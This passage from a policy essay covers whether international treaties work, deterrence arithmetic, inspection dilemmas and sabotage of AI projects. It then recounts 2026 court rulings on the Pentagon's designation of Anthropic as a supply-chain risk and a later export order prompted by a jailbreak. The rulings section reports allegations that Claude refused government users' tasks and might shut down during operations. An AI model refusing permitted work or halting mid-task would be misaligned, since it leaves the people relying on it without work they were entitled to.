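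Downs and colleagues illustrate the connection with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. To support a 5% cut, each country needs to threaten only two rounds of retaliation, because cheating on such a small cut gains little. But even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern suggests that a ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because it would ask governments to give up something that many of them expect to be enormously valuable. Their compliance with easy agreements, such as those to deliver each other's mail, is weak evidence that they would comply with such a ban.

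### What 224 evaluations found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims. His co-author Mathieu Poirier answers the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* with "Not really." The review took ten years. The team searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

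The pooled studies found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not designed to protect children, was associated with less child labour.

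Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues and casts doubt on the faith Chayes and Chayes put in transparency. It doesn't show that treaties need armed force, since fines and expulsion are closer to outcasting than to an airstrike.

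The review's main finding is less decisive than it sounds. "No measurable benefit" covers both treaties that failed and treaties that researchers have hardly studied, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The team also converted every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so that it could combine outcomes as different as tariffs and torture. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms may also differ from the others in ways that the studies didn't capture. For example, governments may accept penalties most readily when they already expect to comply.

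### Treaties that only the willing join

Selection bias affects almost every comparison between countries inside and outside a treaty. Suppose 100 countries consider a treaty against nuclear weapons. Eighty have no interest in building them, so they join. The other twenty stay out to keep the option, and ten of them build a bomb. No member has nuclear weapons and half the non-members do, even though the treaty hasn't changed what any country did.

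In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from countries' existing willingness to make such commitments. They estimated that willingness from each country's record of joining other treaties and adjusted for it when comparing members with non-members. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, though a government's secret interest in a bomb might not affect which other treaties it joins. The result also suggests that a particular security treaty can work even if such treaties do poorly on average.

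Selection can also make enforcement look less effective than it is. Economic sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way, but Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this record leaves out the governments that never started one. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. Using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to begin a weapons programme after that. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated, with little American trade or aid to lose, so the sanctions against them failed.

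If the threat of a chip embargo works the same way, embargoes would be imposed mainly on the countries best able to ignore them, so the share that stopped a project would understate how well the threat works.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had a history of violent conflict with the target. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* reports that other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for violent conflict. The matching result makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't show that past conflict causes attacks.

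Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation keeps states from attacking nuclear programs. Some leaders, however, have cited such fears. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials expected international condemnation. George W. Bush wrote that he refused to bomb Syria's reactor because an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". Leaders may give flattering reasons for their restraint, but fear of condemnation could also decide a few close cases without noticeably changing the averages.

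Every country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India had also built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks other states fear autocrats more because autocrats face few restraints at home. If AI enforcement followed this pattern, a data centre in Brazil would be much safer from attack than an identical one in Iran. Supporters of a ban say a superintelligence would be equally dangerous wherever someone built it, so they would have trouble defending strikes only on old enemies.

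In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007 worked. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because the bombs often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important buildings were. The successful raids came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify in law. Sixteen attacks are too few for precise estimates, especially as several hit the same programme.

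The number of targets also matters. In Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the whole programme depended on one building. Fuhrmann's chapter, written before the strikes of 2025, lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

### How large a punishment has to be

A simple condition connects inspections, penalties and the temptation to cheat. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses will comply if

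d × e × L > G

Here d is the chance that others detect the cheating, e is the chance that they punish it once they detect it, L is the loss the punishment inflicts, and G is the gain from cheating, which the cheat is assumed to keep. If d and e are both 0.5, a cheat has a one-in-four chance of being punished. With a gain of 100, the loss has to be more than 400 to deter cheating.

| Chance of detection (d) | Chance that punishment follows (e) | Loss needed to deter a gain of 100 |
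|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More than 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | More than 222 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | More than 123 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 1,111 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | More than 10,000 |

In the fourth row the inspectors are excellent, but the treaty is weak because its members hardly ever act on what the inspectors find. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in 1961 in an article called *After Detection—What?*

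Downs and colleagues write that fairness "must take a back seat" when states choose a punishment, because the cheat must lose at least as much from it as it could gain by cheating. International law, however, requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury. If a violation gained the cheat 100 and did about 100 of harm to everyone else, a punishment anywhere near 400 would be disproportionate. To deter cheating with lawful punishments, a treaty therefore needs detection and punishment to be almost certain.

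The other members can also take away what the cheater gained. If they seize the chips and delete the forbidden model whenever they punish, the cheater keeps its gain of 100 only three times in four, and the extra loss needed to deter cheating falls from 400 to 300. But someone may have copied the model before they delete it.

For superintelligence, all four numbers are guesses, and people disagree most about G. A government that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world may think the gain is larger than any loss its rivals could inflict. One that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would expect to lose by cheating, so it needs no threat to comply. Convincing governments of the danger might therefore do more for a ban than doubling the penalties. Unlike under an ordinary treaty, punishment may also have to come before the violation is complete, because nobody may be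 able to punish a state once it has built a superintelligence and controls it.

Chayes and Chayes would object that officials rarely make such calculations. That is probably true for air traffic rules, but a government would surely think hard about a technology that might decide the next war.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Letting inspectors look everywhere would raise d, but governments often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can secretly invest in weapons, and another can arm in response, attack, or offer a deal. Inspections make secret investment easier to catch, but the inspecting state may also learn from them where to aim its missiles or whom to recruit for a coup.

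Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the deal and attacking. Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose too many military secrets. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even though both would be better off without an arms race.

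Coe and Vaynman show that some arms control deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. With perfect monitoring, a state that saw its rival break the deal would be no worse off than if there had been no deal, and both would save the cost of the weapons while the deal lasted. So on this account, mistrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare.

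The evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991, when it had little left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission. Governments also had other reasons to arm, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much spending the fear of inspections caused.

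The severity of the problem depends on what inspectors have to look at. Plants that make material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so checking them reveals little else. Turning the material into a bomb takes only a small workshop, which could be on any military base, so a ban on that step would require inspectors to search every base.

Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could count the chips in a large data centre without learning many secrets. To find out what the chips are doing, they might have to read the training code, as the draft AI treaty would let them do. A rival could use that code to build a better model, and if the building also served the army, inspectors might learn about war plans. A device that reported only the number of calculations would reveal much less, but both governments would have to trust it.

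Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be milder in a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, because much is already public there. The United States might therefore accept inspections more readily than China, though its AI companies guard their methods closely. The two countries' politics could also change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a new leader or domestic unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their weapons, according to New Books Network.

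### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states could restrain AI without a treaty by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. If a country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. The three writers called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and advised governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate.

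Sabotage changes the deterrence condition because it works mainly by depriving the violator of the gain from cheating. It also leaves each government to judge for itself when a rival has gone too far. Without an agreed threshold or an inspectors' report, a government that stopped well short of superintelligence might be bombed anyway.

Critics have mainly doubted that the threat is credible. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. AI also improves in small steps, so there may never be an obvious moment to act, and waiting another month will always look safer than starting a war. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments might not be able to tell how close a rival was, and so could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

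A model published in 2026 estimates how long a government attack on chips or chip factories would delay superintelligence. It forecasts how many chips the United States and China will have and how quickly more computing power leads to better algorithms, then recalculates each country's timeline with chips or chip factories removed. The resulting delays are roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model delays it by more than three years.

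Bombing the largest data centres achieves little by itself. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its suppliers will add 200 in the next year and 600 in the year after. If an attack destroys 90 of the first 100, the country will have 210 units after a year instead of 300, and 810 after two years instead of 900. In the model, destroying the factories that make advanced chips causes a much longer delay, but only if it happens before the country has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both data centres and factories extends the period in which strikes are useful. The longest delays come from bombing new data centres for as long as the other side keeps building them, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary war.

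The country under attack could also give its surviving chips to its leading AI company. If that company had been using 20 of the country's 100 units of computing power for research, and an attack destroyed half of the total, the government could give it nine tenths of the remaining 50 units, or 45. In the model, this kind of reallocation nearly cancels the effect of a large attack, and after a weak one the company can end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

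Several of the model's inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many calculations superintelligence would take, or how fast AI will speed up AI research. The model assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing power is about 14% and will fall to 9%, but data on that share are sparse. It also assumes that the government under attack pays for new data centres at the planned rate, though private investors might refuse to build data centres that another country was likely to bomb. The model counts only attacks on chips and chip factories. Killing researchers or wrecking the power grid might cause longer delays, but would be even harder to justify.

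The broad result seems more reliable than the figures, because it depends mostly on how quickly a country can replace what it has lost. It also fits what Kreps and Fuhrmann found about nuclear plants, where early strikes worked best and had the weakest justification. A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if governments used it to agree on a treaty, but they would have to negotiate just after one of them had destroyed several dozen sites on another's territory.

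### Promises from a country too strong to punish

A government might attack because it fears what a rival would do with superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could remove that fear by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

Countries usually keep such promises partly because others can punish them if they don't. A country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation or its trade. The people who made the promise may also have left office by then, or power may have changed what they want.

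To show good faith, a government has to accept a loss that it would suffer only if it broke its word. Spending a lot of money wouldn't help, because a government that secretly planned to dominate the world would spend the same amount, having even more to gain from not being attacked first. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. They acknowledge that a country powerful enough to conquer its rivals might seize the chips back, and that one that AI had made immensely rich might not miss them.

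Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that isn't sure what will happen, because a promise it only partly believes could still prevent a war. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, an 80% chance that the United States will get there first if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use that power to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these give a 38% chance of disaster. If a war that prevented the disaster would be 30% as bad as the disaster, China has a reason to attack. An American promise that lowered the last figure from 60% to 40% would reduce the chance of disaster to 26%, making peace the better choice.

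These figures are invented, and no government could calculate its own with any confidence. But they show why modest measures might be worth taking, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes or appointing officials with a record of restraint.

A ban on superintelligence would avoid part of the problem, because nobody would have to promise not to abuse a system that doesn't exist. The United States and China would still have to convince everyone else that they weren't building one in secret. Patell and Guest note that ruling out hidden data centres in the United States might mean tracking large amounts of computing power there, which would require the kind of inspections that Coe and Vaynman say governments fear. The inspecting state would have to promise not to use what it learned to choose targets, and other governments will find that promise harder to believe after the strikes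 on Iran's inspected sites.

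## American state action against private technology developers, and the courts' rulings

The United States has often coerced domestic companies. It has seized factories, stopped a magazine from publishing an article, and kept an industry under government ownership. American courts have allowed some of these actions and blocked others. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's treatment of Anthropic.

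### Uranium and steel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is probably the closest American precedent for a ban on superintelligence. Under the act, only the government could own fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone who had some was required to hand it over in return for compensation. The act also controlled information about atomic weapons and fuel, even if no official had ever seen it. If a physicist worked out a bomb design on his own, the design was secret as soon as he thought of it. Lawyers came to call such knowledge "born secret".

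Congress met little resistance from business, because the army had built the atomic industry and private companies had almost nothing to lose. By 1954 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and Congress let them own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. So governments sometimes give up emergency powers, though the secrecy rules are still in force. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to pass, because companies would lose a valuable business they already have.

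In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman did not ask Congress before ordering his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. The owners sued, and less than two months after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to take the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories during strikes and had decided against it.

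Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion later became more influential than the main one. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he defies its wishes. A president who seized data centres would therefore have a strong case if a law passed by Congress allowed it, and a very weak one if Congress had just voted such a law down.

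Truman thought the decision was badly wrong, but he returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. Anyone who thinks the final say belongs to those who can inflict violence has to explain why a president commanding an army at war obeyed a court with no forces of its own.

Congress usually has to pay for property that it takes, but it can often restrict how people use their property without paying. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop. In 1979 it had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even though people who already owned feathers received no compensation. Confiscating AI chips would resemble taking the raisins, while forbidding the owners to train large models on their chips would be more like the feather ban.

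### A bomb design and an encryption program

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and factory tours. The government sued under the atomic secrecy rules, and a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, stopped publication. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war that would end everyone's freedom.

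People who want to ban superintelligence reason in much the same way and face the same difficulty. Warren had to guess how much the article would help anyone build a bomb. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled. As far as anyone knows, no country has used the article to build a bomb.

During the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, partly because officials could refuse a licence without justifying the decision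 to a judge. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

The two cases matter most for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would have governments forbid some AI research and forbid teaching or publishing it. If the American government tried this, it would cite Warren's ruling, and the researchers would cite the ruling in Bernstein's case. A limit on training runs would be easier to defend, because running 10,000 chips in a warehouse is not obviously speech.

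### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute that led Ben Thompson and Noah Smith to write about the monopoly of force began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

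The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, with Judge Rita Lin setting out the undisputed facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

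On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

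Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

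Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3 under two statutes. A 2010 law applies to the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to government agencies more widely. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a law that agencies have rarely used.

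The 2018 act sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9. By then more than a hundred business customers had asked the company what the government's actions meant for them, and it estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### The ruling in San Francisco

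Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She wrote that the department was free to stop using Claude but had gone much further.

The department's written case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained that the company has no access to a model once the department has installed it, so it can't see what soldiers type, alter the model or switch it off. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers instead raised the concern that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws, but conceded that this was true of any company's AI.

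The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Michael's memo said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's post had accused the company of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

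One of Lin's arguments is less convincing. The government's lawyers said the department would worry about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the terms. But Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it could have.

Lin also held that, since there was no emergency, the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and heard its answer before acting. She found that the 2010 statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that a supplier doesn't become one by arguing over a contract. Hegseth also skipped safeguards that Congress had written into the law. He was supposed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he listed none. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead.

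Hegseth ordered military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the order and suggested that he could not have meant what he said. Dean Ball had correctly argued in March that Hegseth almost certainly lacked this power.

Anthropic cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin thought it had not shown this. Presidents have more room to decline to buy something than to seize a factory. Lin still blocked most agencies from carrying out the order, because she thought its purpose was retaliation.

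### The ruling in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

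Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaign for AI safety, but he didn't think the campaign was the reason for the exclusion. He relied heavily on the order of events, as the passages in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million even though the company had been calling for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only after Anthropic rejected a term that the department considered essential.

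Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute didn't authorise what Hegseth had done, so she didn't need to decide whether he had also violated the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported that at the May hearing she sharply criticised his decision. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the court didn't split along party lines.

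### Why the courts disagreed

The judges were applying statutes with partly different wording. The 2010 statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. An American company with no hostile intentions is still a person, and a court can describe training a model to refuse orders as manipulating it. Lin and Katsas could therefore both have read their statutes correctly.

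If Katsas read the law correctly, Congress has given officials a great deal of power. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apparently exclude any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's statements about the law suggest that it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes the related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

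The two judges also viewed the same incidents differently. One refusal in Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation was about a question an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation. Lin thought these episodes showed nothing sinister. Katsas's view did not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions, because a model that fails at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed regardless.

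The judges' disagreement about Hegseth's motives is harder to reconcile. Michael's memo complained about both the contract terms and the company's statements to the press, which suggests mixed motives. In such cases, the outcome depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Once Lin was satisfied that Anthropic's criticism had been a substantial reason for the punishment, she required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. Katsas instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

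Katsas was also judging a narrower action. Anthropic's refusal explains quite well why the department stopped buying Claude and kept it out of its contractors' military work, but not why Hegseth tried to prevent an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements. Only Lin had to rule on that order, which is the strongest evidence that Hegseth wanted to punish the company.

The courts differed on notice too. Katsas was satisfied that the department had told Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards, which the 2018 act permits when a security need is urgent. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it sued. In August the same appeals court had held that Hesai, a Chinese company, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon put it on a public list of Chinese military companies. A different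 statute governed that case, but it is odd that an American company was denied the same right five weeks later.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on because it didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. It weighed that concern against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", though Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars.

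Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best short case for the government. He accepts that officials can't end a court case by saying "national security", but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over its lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the government to buy from someone else. It would also justify telling contractors not to build military systems on Claude, which is roughly what the appeals court allowed.

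On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown a bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

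If both decisions stand, Anthropic can't sell Claude to the Pentagon or supply it to contractors for Pentagon work. Anthropic can sell Claude to other federal agencies, and military contractors can use it for their civilian business.

### The order of June 12

While these cases were under way, the government took a second action against Anthropic. At 5:23 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by switching both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality that evening.

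The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety controls. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak of Fable, and the officials then called Amodei. He tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It also said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a Reuters story reprinted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). Publishing a jailbreak teaches people to use it, which may be a good reason to keep the details from the public but not from the company that has to fix it.

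The order was never published, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that act, the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent many such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product previously free of export controls.

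American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an export order could apply to people inside the country. But Fable's customers never receive a copy of the model. They type questions and get answers from a computer in a data centre. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet was a service, and so not in itself an export. Anthropic could have argued that access to Fable was the same kind of service.

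The order was also a sudden change of policy. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it would scrap Joe Biden's rule on AI exports because it would have burdened American companies. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that there were no rules for switching off a model. This is a stronger objection than his claim that the models make people safer, because even someone who thinks Fable should never have been on sale can want the government to say in advance what would justify withdrawing it.

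Anthropic's representatives met administration officials in Washington the following Monday. The shutdown was temporary, and by December the public could use a later version of the model, Fable 5.2.

*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report from The Verge that OpenAI later agreed, at the administration's request, to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of business customers. The government's concern therefore extended beyond Anthropic, which partly weakens some observers' suspicion that it was singling the company out again. Still, Anthropic was treated differently, since it received an order after its release rather than a request beforehand. The request to OpenAI would also have been hard to refuse, because the government had just shut down a competitor's product.

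### How a ban passed by Congress would compare

The Sanders and Casar bill includes much harsher penalties, such as long prison terms, than anything the government did to Anthropic. In most other respects, a statute like it would protect a developer better.

| | Supply-chain-risk designation | Order of June 12 | Ban passed by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Two procurement laws, with courts divided on whether they allowed it | Probably an export law, used in a new way | A law written for the purpose |
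| Published reasons | Social media posts, then a short memo that came out in court | No official text | Public text, hearings and debate |
| Notice | Three days to accept new terms, but no hearing on the alleged risk | Almost none | Depends on the start date and the wording |
| Equal treatment | Anthropic only | Anthropic only, with a later request to OpenAI | Every developer the rule covers |
| Review by courts | Two courts, with opposite results | Limited by the export law | A criminal trial, plus challenges to the law itself |

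Authorisation matters most. Congress passed the procurement laws to keep saboteurs out of government computers and the export law to keep weapons technology from foreign enemies. In passing them, it was not deciding whether Americans should be able to use Fable. If Congress voted on a ban, it would decide that question openly, and voters could punish legislators who got it wrong.

A statute can still fail to give fair warning. The bill would impose an immediate pause, and its list of forbidden traits is vague. It shares some of these faults with the June order, but Congress could correct them before passing it.

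Anthropic could challenge the designation in court because Congress had allowed such challenges. The export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging government agencies, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer export orders when they are unsure of their case. Under a criminal ban, they would have to prove guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt before they could imprison anyone.

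Congress can also treat companies unequally. In 2024 it passed a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump took office and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that order while he arranged a sale. An AI ban could also go unenforced. A president who could choose which companies to prosecute under it would have much the same power over them as Hegseth claimed over Anthropic, even though Congress had passed the law.

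### What a court ruling can show about legitimacy

Judges decide whether officials had the legal power to act, and they sometimes uphold acts that are deeply unjust. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an order that forced Japanese Americans out of their homes on the West Coast. The Court disowned the decision in 2018.

In the September ruling, the majority asked whether Hegseth had stayed within a broad statute and had adequate support for his conclusions. A judge can answer yes to both and still think he behaved disgracefully, so the ruling doesn't show that the government treated Anthropic fairly.

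A ruling against the government can matter more, because an official who acts without legal power can't invoke Jeremy Waldron's and Thomas Christiano's democratic argument for obeying laws one disagrees with. Hegseth's order to military contractors fails for this reason alone, since his own lawyers could find no statute authorizing it. Michael Huemer would care much less about the missing statute than about whether Anthropic was dangerous.

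Courts can help with that question too, because they make officials produce evidence. Michael had told his superiors that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. Within six months, the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim. A developer who thinks officials have exaggerated the danger of her model would want the same chance to make them prove it.

Foreign developers might not get an American court to rule on whether an attack on their property was justified. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a privately owned medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Bill Clinton's administration said the factory was linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden, but the evidence later looked increasingly doubtful. The owner sued, and in 2010 the full D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case without deciding whether the attack had been a mistake, holding that such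 decisions belong to the president and Congress. If American missiles hit a private data centre in São Paulo, an American court would probably dismiss the owner's case for the same reason.

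## What opinion polls show about support for AI bans

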